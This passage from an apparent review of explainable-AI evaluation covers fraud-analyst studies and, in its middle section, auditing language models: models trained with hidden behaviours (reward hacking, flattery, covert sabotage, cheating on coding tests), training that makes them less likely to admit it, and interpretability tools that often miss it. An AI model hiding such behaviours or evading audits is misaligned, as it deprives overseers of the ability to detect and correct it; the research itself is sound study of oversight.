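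### Fraud analysts and a balanced sample

Experiments with professionals are rare, and some don't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. In 2018, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues tested a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's oxygen level may fall during surgery. Five anaesthetists judged the risk better with the system's predictions and SHAP explanations than without them. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that the study didn't test the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

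In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) included that condition. They worked with three professional fraud analysts and the fraud model of a large online retailer. The model gives each order a risk score. The retailer's system approves orders with low scores and declines those with high scores. Analysts review most of the rest, where the model is least certain. The analysts can see details such as the addresses, the items and the history of the card.

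The analysts first saw only the data on each order. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation of the score. The explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. It listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. Analysts reviewed 200 orders in each of the first two stages and 300 with each kind of explanation. The researchers selected the orders so that half were fraudulent.

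| Shown to the analyst | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

The score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to about chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover 5.5 to 8.7 points of the loss. The loss was statistically significant at the study's lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08), but none of the gains from explanations was. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the study had attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported no such gain.

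The study was also too small to be conclusive. Jesus and colleagues chose 300 orders per explanation to detect differences of 15 points, nearly twice the largest gain they saw. Since the stages always came in the same sequence, practice or fatigue could also have caused some of the differences.

The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster, and they were significantly slower with it than with TreeInterpreter. LIME's explanations may have been too repetitive to be useful. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107 features, and its most common one appeared in 45% of explanations.

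### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new orders, but made it more like the analysts' job. Only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the actual rate among orders that analysts review. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague instead of approving or blocking it themselves.

Each of the seven conditions had 500 orders. Five conditions were the same as before, and the other two used placebo explanations. One placebo listed features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

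Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a retailer loses more from some than from others. The researchers therefore calculated percent dollar regret, or PDR, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. For an order worth v dollars, they used these estimates:

- An approved legitimate order brings in v now and 3v from the customer's later purchases, or 4v in total.
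- A blocked legitimate order has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. The expected loss is 0.5v + 0.1 × 3v = 0.8v.
- An approved fraud costs 3v, which covers the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

The measure is then

PDR = (sum of 0.8v over blocked legitimate orders + sum of 3v over approved frauds) / (sum of 4v over all legitimate orders)

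so missing a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as blocking a legitimate order of the same value. An escalated order counts as a correct decision but adds ten minutes to the time.

| Shown to the analyst | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
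| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03), but it did not significantly reduce PDR, because it mainly kept analysts from blocking legitimate orders, and each of those mistakes loses little money. For 100 orders of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent, the analysts' error rates imply that they would block about 16 legitimate orders with only the data and about 10 with the score as well. They would miss almost 8 frauds either way. Blocking six fewer legitimate orders adds 6 points to accuracy, but at 0.8v each it saves only 4.8v out of a possible 340v, or 1.4%. The measured improvement in PDR was smaller, at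 0.6 points, partly because real orders vary in value.

An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if all orders had the same value, approving every order would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the real analysts lost in any condition. A company that judged analysts by accuracy would therefore reward them for approving fraudulent orders.

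The results with LIME look like a mild version of this policy. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition, but also the highest PDR. Compared with having the score alone, analysts with LIME blocked fewer legitimate orders (8% instead of 12%) and caught fewer frauds (38.7% instead of 49.3%). The difference in frauds caught could easily be chance, because it amounts to about eight frauds out of the roughly 75 in each condition. None of the explanations changed PDR or accuracy significantly compared with the score alone. Analysts declined significantly fewer orders with LIME or SHAP, so the explanations may have made them more lenient. The study found no evidence that explanations helped, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

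The clearest results concern speed. The score reduced the average time per order by about 28 seconds, while adding SHAP increased it by about 16 seconds and adding TreeInterpreter by about 14. Much of the saving from the score depends on the assumption that each escalation takes ten minutes. Analysts escalated 2.2% of orders with the score, compared with 5.9% without it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

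The costs in PDR are also estimates. The researchers guessed the value of later purchases from how often customers returned, which was 2.3 times a year on average. They set the chance of losing a blocked sale at 50% because they could not measure it from the records, and relied on the analysts' opinion for the cost of fraud. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues report that changing these values did not alter their conclusions.

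### Why the two studies disagree

PDR, the money-based measure, explains only part of the difference between the studies. The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second. PDR shows that this gain was worth little to the retailer, but it can't explain why accuracy rose at all.

The fraud rate explains another part of the difference between the two studies. If the analysts in the first study had made each kind of mistake at the same rate on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with only the data, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with the explanations. Explanations would look slightly better than the data alone instead of worse, because analysts with explanations blocked fewer legitimate orders. But the score without an explanation would still come last, so the two studies' results for it would still differ.

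This calculation assumes that analysts behave the same way at both fraud rates, which may be wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud may do badly when half of the orders are fraudulent. The analysts caught at most 36% of the frauds in the first study, compared with about 49% in the second when they had the data alone or the data and the score. But by the second study they also had more experience and could escalate difficult orders. Measuring the effect of the fraud rate would require a new experiment that changes only that rate.

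### Confidence and placebos

Explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions when they had only the data and 24% when they also had the score. The figure rose to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although they lost the most revenue with LIME. Despite being more confident, they did not escalate fewer orders.

The analysts could tell a bad explanation from a reasonable one. They rated the information in the placebo conditions as worse than the data alone, even though they still had all the data and the score. But they did not make measurably better decisions with real explanations than with placebos, as their PDR was about the same with both.

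The order of the conditions makes this comparison less certain. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, and by then they may have learned to ignore explanations. In interviews, one analyst described giving up on explanations that did not make sense, which made the work faster. Another read each explanation carefully and checked it against the data, perhaps more thoroughly than the job would normally allow.

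These three people were the only analysts available for this work, so the results apply well to the retailer's situation but much less to other analysts. Less experienced analysts might benefit more from explanations, and so might analysts who learn afterwards which of their decisions were wrong, as these three normally do in their jobs. It may also have been hard for explanations to help in this setting, because the analysts mainly reviewed orders the model was unsure about.

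### Deceptive reviews and review sentiment

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two experiments, and explanations appear to have helped much more in one than in the other. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative.

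For hotel reviews, the explanations were similar reviews or highlighted words, and one condition highlighted words at random. For book and beer reviews, some explanations came from human experts. The others came from the model and gave reasons for its most likely answer, for both answers, or for whichever of these two options an adaptive rule selected. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, that Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculated for each kind of explanation.

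| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| | Random words highlighted | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Most likely answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| | Both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| | Adaptive | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| | Expert | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Most likely answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
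| | Both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| | Adaptive | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| | Expert | 0 | −1 to 1 |

The difference between the tasks makes sense given how people performed without explanations. They were poor at recognising deceptive reviews, so their decisions reflected little of the available information and left a lot of room for improvement. When they judged sentiment, their decisions already reflected almost all the useful information in the explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that their framework would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the experiment.

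That claim rests on two experiments whose results were already known. The calculation also needs data on the decisions people make without explanations, so researchers who wanted to use it in advance would have to run a small pilot first. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend running such a pilot and choosing the explanations that add most to what its participants already know.

An explanation can directly give people information about the right answer, or it can help them use the information in the review itself. The prediction for the sentiment task relies on the first kind of help, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman found to be close to zero. But they also found that most of the potential benefit in the deception task came from the second kind, and they warn that ranking explanations by the first may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

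In their biopsy example, the patient data could add about 0.12 to the expected utility of the doctors' inferred decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the explanations by themselves would add little. A researcher would run a trial with doctors based on the first figure but might cancel it based on the second.

It is harder to explain why random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points, since they cannot show which words suggest deception. The interval for this gain overlaps with the one for real highlights. Perhaps any highlighting made the model look more competent, so people followed its advice more often. This would raise accuracy if the model was much better at the task than they were, as the models were in the similar experiment by Arora and colleagues.

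If the explanations raised accuracy only by making people follow the model more often, people would also have followed more of its wrong advice, and would have done at least as well by copying every prediction. Average accuracy can't distinguish this from a real improvement in judgment, but separate counts of how often people followed right and wrong advice could.

### Whether an explanation must let people check the answer

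*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a general reason for the poor results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the model's advice. For example, if a model says that a tenant may end a lease early and quotes the clause that allows it, the tenant can read the clause and check whether the model is right. A list of the features behind a fraud score doesn't allow such a check. It may show that a new delivery address raised the score, but not whether someone has stolen the card.

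Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that this treats an explanation as useful only if it directly reveals the right answer, when an explanation can also help by being correlated with the right answer. The warning described in "What an explanation is worth for a decision" is an example, because an ideal reasoner could use it to raise accuracy even though no single warning proved that the advice was wrong. They also point out that even a general statement of a model's accuracy, identical for every case, could help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge.

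This reply refutes the claim that people must be able to confirm the answer. Defenders of verifiability could respond that a warning does help people verify advice, because it is evidence that the advice is wrong. But this makes their claim much weaker, since almost any useful explanation gives some evidence about whether the advice is right.

Making explanations verifiable may still be good practical advice. The ideal reasoner knows how often a warning accompanies wrong advice, but a real person has to learn this from many cases with known outcomes. Someone who can read the relevant clause of a lease doesn't need that training. People who saw example photographs in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues didn't need it either, because they could see when a dish didn't match.

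The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues in interviews that they wanted both kinds of help. They asked for explanations they could easily check against other parts of the order, as Fok and Weld would recommend. They also thought it would help to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier orders. This wouldn't verify the advice on a new order, but it would give them the kind of statistical information that Guo, Ustun and Hullman have in mind.

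An experiment could distinguish between the two views by using explanations that are correlated with the model's mistakes but don't let anyone check its advice. If people made better decisions with these explanations only after practising on cases with feedback, that would support Guo, Ustun and Hullman's view of what is possible and Fok and Weld's view of what to expect from untrained people.

### When a helpful explanation stops helping

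The house-price experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues had a more positive result with the first of its two models. Highlighting what that model could add helped people more than ordinary SHAP values did. The highlights reduced people's error by 6.94 points with the first model, but by only 5.31 points (95% interval 4.80 to 5.83) with the second, which used only the four features that people could understand. The average reduction for the second model across all three conditions was 5.96 points, so people who saw ordinary SHAP values or no explanation must have improved by about 6.3 points on average if the groups were of similar size. The highlights seem to have hindered people when the model had less to add, so a company that tested them with one model could not assume that they would help with another.

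The reductions compare people's revised estimates with the ones they had made alone, so they show that the advice helped. Complementary performance would also require the revised estimates to be more accurate than the model's predictions, which were off by about 14% on average, and the reductions don't measure that.

Appropriate reliance also needs a different test when people estimate house prices, because they can move part of the way towards a prediction instead of following or overriding it. Someone who always moves halfway will improve when the prediction is good and may get worse when it is bad. Researchers could separate the houses where the model's prediction was closer to the true price than the person's first estimate from those where it was further away. An explanation that produced appropriate reliance would make people move further towards the prediction in the first group and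 less far in the second.

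## Auditing language models with interpretability tools

An auditor has to reach a conclusion about the model itself, for example that a language model quietly favours one country when it discusses foreign policy, whereas fraud analysts and people estimating house prices use explanations to judge one case at a time. Some auditing tools read the model's activations, the internal numbers from which a sparse autoencoder extracts features. Researchers can test whether such a tool helps by planting a behaviour in a language model, much as they plant faults in image classifiers, and seeing whether auditors find it.

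### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. Another group investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is, and reports what it finds. The first group knows the answer, so it can judge the report objectively. The auditor can be a person or an AI agent (a language model that plans an investigation, runs tools and writes up its conclusions). If auditors play with and without a tool, the difference in their success rates measures how much the tool helps.

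In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had people play the game. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This result is often relevant to claims about sparse autoencoders, which were among the tools in the game, but it can't show how much they contributed. Marks and colleagues also used methods that don't read activations, such as having the model write the user's next message. Even if the three successful teams had all had a tool that the fourth lacked, the one team to fail would be the team without it a quarter of the time by chance. To establish that the tool helped, researchers would need to randomly assign many teams to work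 with or without it and give them all the same access to everything else.

Such an experiment is hard to run with people because someone who has learned the answer can't play again, and expert auditors are scarce and differ in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaces them with AI agents, which can start over any number of times. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

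Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a program for searching the training data were key to winning. But it had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on other games. The human teams don't provide a precise comparison, since the 95% confidence interval for three successes in four attempts is about 19% to 99%.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single game can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it, from example conversations or from documents describing it, with two kinds of further training that made the model less likely to admit it.

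The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of audited model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

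Three of the tools change how the investigator prompts the model. Text completion has the model continue plain text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling starts its reply with chosen words. There are also assisted versions, in which a separate language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once. The table gives the reported overall success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
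|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five white-box tools read or alter the model's internals. One changes the model's activations as it writes, to push it towards honest answers, and another steers it towards confessing. The third, the logit lens, translates activations from a middle layer into the words they favour. The fourth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The fifth is a sparse autoencoder.

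White-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the less effective further training. On these models, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. On models that had the more effective further training, white-box tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

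Assisted text completion's lead also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types of model trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. It would look much less useful in a collection with fewer document-trained models.

The comparison also restricts the white-box tools more. The investigator could give the assisted tools a hint about what to test, but the results it saw from the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle always came from the same 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only when a user mentions a particular law, activations from unrelated prompts may contain no sign of it. The X-ray experiment had the same problem with the hospital tag.

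The scoring is lenient in two ways. One correct guess in ten counts as success, and the nine wrong guesses don't lower the score, although a company would have to investigate them. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the score doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a problem in a harmless model.

A model may also have faults other than the planted behaviour. While checking their models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some continued past the end of their own replies and invented a response from the user. An error in the training data had caused this, so the researchers corrected the data and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an investigator who reported this behaviour would have been scored as wrong, even though the model did have the fault.

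### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without a full investigation. In one test, they ran each tool on fixed inputs, gave all its output to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt, and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but did not help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

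One cause is that investigators neglect useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the investigator never used it. Bad leads can also distract investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who only chatted with it. Half of the investigators who read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model had a self-preservation goal.

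Other investigators see the evidence but don't form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Judging whether a feature fits a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour from the feature.

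Sparse autoencoders worked well on another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The autoencoder features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. On the version of this model that was easiest to audit, the number of successful runs rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. But activation oracles reached 14, and two of the assisted prompting tools reached 15. Testing only this model would have made sparse autoencoders look far more useful than they were across the full set of models.

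Part of the gap may come from how the tools were tested. In the prefilling test, the researchers supplied 50 inputs designed to draw out confessions, while the investigator had to invent its own. The sparse autoencoder test used one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the investigator received results from 50 prompts. The tests and the investigations therefore differed in the inputs given to the tool as well as in who read the output. Giving the saved output from each investigation to a new reader would separate these two causes.

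*How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly uses 163 medical models with planted biases to measure how much relevant information a tool's output contains separately from how well an auditing agent investigates with the tool. Agents found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When they could only talk to the models, their success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words. A tool's score can therefore depend on the choice of models as much as on the quality of the tool.

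### A simulated audit with a known maximum

Unlike AuditBench, Guo and colleagues calculate how much an ideal investigator could learn from a tool, but for a much simpler audit. They trained two text models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. The auditor sees a text and the sparse-autoencoder features that mattered most for it, and decides whether the model learned from toxic comments. Auditors are scored on accuracy.

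For an ideal reasoner, the value of the explanation rises with each of the first three features and then levels off. With three features, other information could add only about 4% of the theoretic value.

Guo and colleagues prompted a language model, Qwen3-14B, to simulate human decisions in the audit, so no people took part. Showing the model one or two features did not change its average accuracy. Showing it three raised accuracy by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04. The model kept improving after the third feature, although the later ones gave an ideal reasoner almost no new information. Perhaps they repeated the evidence in a form that was easier to recognise. Guo and colleagues conclude that the simulated auditor missed much of the available information, and suggest training as a remedy.

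However, the maximum may be unrealistically high. The ideal reasoner knows how often each feature appears in each of these two models, so it could tell them apart by any difference, even one unrelated to toxicity. A real auditor of an unfamiliar model does not know these frequencies and must work out what a feature means. Repeating the calculation with many pairs of models, and testing the reasoner on pairs it had not seen, would give a more realistic maximum.

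### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether interpretability tools help explain behaviours that arise naturally. Its program runs a language model on ordinary users' prompts, looks for unexpected responses, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the program renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names probably caused the mistake.

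These experiments provide the correct answers for a form of counterfactual simulation. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors can also use one tool up to five times. The tool is a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of what an activation represents.

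None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. This held for both audited models, and when the researchers replaced the predictor with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools affected the predictor's answers, but the cases where they misled it offset the cases where they helped.

The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims about edits that actually changed the behaviour. An auditor may not need this link when the model has a planted behaviour. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, the word can show up in its activations when nothing in the conversation relates to it, so the auditor only has to notice that it doesn't belong.

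This is a plausible reason why tools have done better in auditing games, but the tasks also differ. In the games, an investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues describe the behaviour and ask what would change it. Running their prediction test on planted behaviours would show which difference matters.

Karvonen and colleagues discuss four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case for using the tool to suggest hypotheses, even if it isn't meant to choose between them, once someone has noticed a behaviour. But it is little evidence about whether the tool could help someone notice the behaviour.

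The test is also a substitute for the questions auditors most need to answer. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability tools would be more valuable where no such check exists, such as when a model may have behaved well because it recognised a test but never mentioned it. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for these harder ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that current tools such as activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains, but it relies on work by Karvonen and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

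### When the auditor is an AI

A language model that stands in for study participants has to respond much as they would, but this isn't necessary when a company uses an AI agent to do its audits, because the agent is the tool's intended user. Comparing the agent's success with and without the tool measures how much the tool helps in practice, even if a person would find the same output confusing.

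Anthropic's agents have helped to audit Claude models before release, and Anthropic also describes them as proxies for human auditors. The 42% success rate directly measures how well the agents audit, though on only one model. To serve as proxies, they would need to have the same difficulties as people. Anthropic says some of their failures resemble those of human auditors, but others, such as losing track of a long investigation, don't. It accepts that this limits what agents can show about which tools would help people.

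Even a direct measurement applies only to the agent tested. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use sparse autoencoders better, or might do so well just by chatting with the model that it no longer needs them. AI agents can also have trouble reading a tool's output. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of sparse autoencoders and activation oracles too long and noisy for their investigator, and had to filter it in several stages.

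People still have to decide what to do with the agent's report, and human studies can measure how well they check it. In a small study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic without trying to hide it, and kept two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent tested all five in conversation. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results.

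He classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The agent's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

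Less experienced auditors may not check so carefully. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But people often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. Whether they relied on the agents too much depends on how often those assessments were wrong.

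It remains unclear whether interpretability tools help people audit a language model or check an agent's audit. Neither study compared people who had the tools with people who didn't, and the game by Marks and colleagues had only four teams, too few to settle the question. Researchers could test this directly by giving people a mix of correct and mistaken reports, showing only half of the people the features behind each conclusion, and measuring which group was better at telling the correct reports from the mistaken ones.

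Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners about what would make an agent-assisted audit useful. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered, how it had produced each finding, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the fault. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing agents.

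## The argument that objective measures cannot replace human studies

An AI agent that audits models is itself the user of its tools, but researchers intend most explanations for people. An objective measure then tests a different reader from the one who matters. The argument that such measures cannot replace human studies starts from this difference:

1. An objective measure shows how well a particular reader, such as an ideal reasoner or a trained program, could do a task with an explanation.
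2. The benefit to people depends on what they actually notice, understand and trust.
3. These human factors differ between explanations, so they can change which explanation is best.
4. Therefore, no objective measure can establish by itself that an explanation benefits people.

Earlier experiments support each premise. An agent given SHAP values detected every case of the missing-ages error, which shows that a well-trained reader could extract this information from them. In the model-selection task, people who had the oracle's maps throughout were right only 75.6% of the time, although the maps always indicated the answer. When the AI misjudged a plate of food, people caught the mistake more often with example photographs than with ingredient lists.

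The third premise has the weakest support. The food experiment shows that people respond differently to different explanations, but it did not rank the explanations by an objective measure, so it could not show whether people's results would contradict such a ranking. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare the two more directly in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They trained SimEvals agents for the second fraud study and tested them on the same orders as the analysts. The table gives percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost, so lower is better. The figure for analysts who saw only the score differs slightly from the published one because Martin and colleagues recalculated it.

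| Shown with the order | Fraud model alone | Agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation clearly helped the agents or the analysts, and Martin and colleagues count this as agreement. The agents' and analysts' rankings of the conditions agree much less. Both groups did worst with LIME, but so did the fraud model, whose decisions don't depend on the explanation. Each condition used different orders, so mistakes on the LIME orders may have cost more. In the other three conditions, the agents' ranking is the exact reverse of the analysts', but all the intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal.

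The conclusion holds despite this weakness because it requires only that human factors can change a ranking, not that they often do. However, how often they do matters more to someone who wants to use a measure to choose between explanations.

The researchers who built these measures agree that they cannot replace human studies. Chen and colleagues describe SimEvals as "intended to inform, not replace, human subject evaluations", and Kenny and colleagues expect their work with language models "not to replace user testing". Chen and Talwalkar's reason is that the agents in SimEvals are not designed to imitate human decisions.

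Martin and colleagues show how objective measures can inform a human study. They retrained the agents without the details of each order, leaving only the score and the explanation. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%), rose to 9.7% with SHAP, and rose significantly with LIME, to 15.2%. This suggests that analysts could work faster from TreeInterpreter's six features than from more than 100 details, with little loss. But the analysts said in interviews that they consider all the features about equally important when an order is legitimate, so the shorter display might not suit them, and only a study with analysts could settle whether it does.

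### Why measures and people disagree

A measure and a human study can disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes the information is present but people don't fully use it, as happened with SHAP and the missing-ages error. Martin and colleagues suggest that fraud analysts lack the time to examine every detail as a program does. Extra detail may also help an agent but overload a person, so Chen and colleagues recommend giving less weight to an agent's score when the explanation is complex. When people don't fully use the information, a simpler display or more training could help.

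People can also misuse the information when the AI makes a mistake. In a dog-breed task, seeing similar training images led participants to accept more of the classifier's wrong labels. An agent's score may not reveal this problem, because the agent can learn to allow for the AI's mistakes. A simpler display might make people's decisions worse if it makes wrong advice more convincing. Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice would show whether this happens.

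Other disagreements occur because people know something that the measure leaves out. A doctor who knows which patients have pacemakers could do better than a limit calculated from records that don't mention them. Chen and colleagues add that people learn better than machines from some kinds of data, in which case an agent would underestimate how useful the explanation is. One reason Martin and colleagues' agents predicted the analysts' individual decisions poorly may be that the analysts knew things about fraud that weren't in the data. Given one order that an analyst had called fraudulent and one that the analyst had not, the agents scored the first higher 68% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fraud model's own score did about as well, at 70% to 73%.

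Finally, an objective measure and a human study may record different outcomes. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment in which participants had to find the article that matched a summary, a stand-in for choosing a suitable reviewer for a scientific paper. Some saw highlights from general-purpose explanation methods. Most of these participants thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. In one example, SHAP's highlights did not clearly mark a passage about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others. Results from a program that checked whether the highlights covered such details would have been consistent with people's decisions but not with their ratings. The researchers' own method, which highlighted phrases similar to those in the summary, led to better decisions than either the general-purpose highlights or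 no highlights.

### Shared errors and better simulators

Someone choosing between explanations may need to know only how they rank. A simulated reader will rank two explanations in the same order as people do if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between people's results. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the errors will be this similar.

Suppose written rationales and heat maps help people equally, but simulated participants score 3 points too high with the rationales and 3 points too low with the heat maps. The errors average zero but create a false gap of 6 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration of how serious this can be. Language-model labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40%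 of the time.

They also cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues, in which language models repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management. Depending on the model, they reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none.

If both of these rates applied to explanations, screening for significant effects would be useless. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates help people. About 16 of these would pass the language model's screening, but so would about 66 of the other 80. Only about a fifth of the candidates that passed would help, the same share as before screening. This is close to a worst case, because the two rates are maxima and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Ranking candidates by the size of the simulated effect could work better,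 since simulated and human effect sizes correlated at about 0.5 and 0.85 in two large collections of studies. But Hullman and colleagues warn that such a ranking contains less information than it appears to, and that only comparisons with human data can show how much less.

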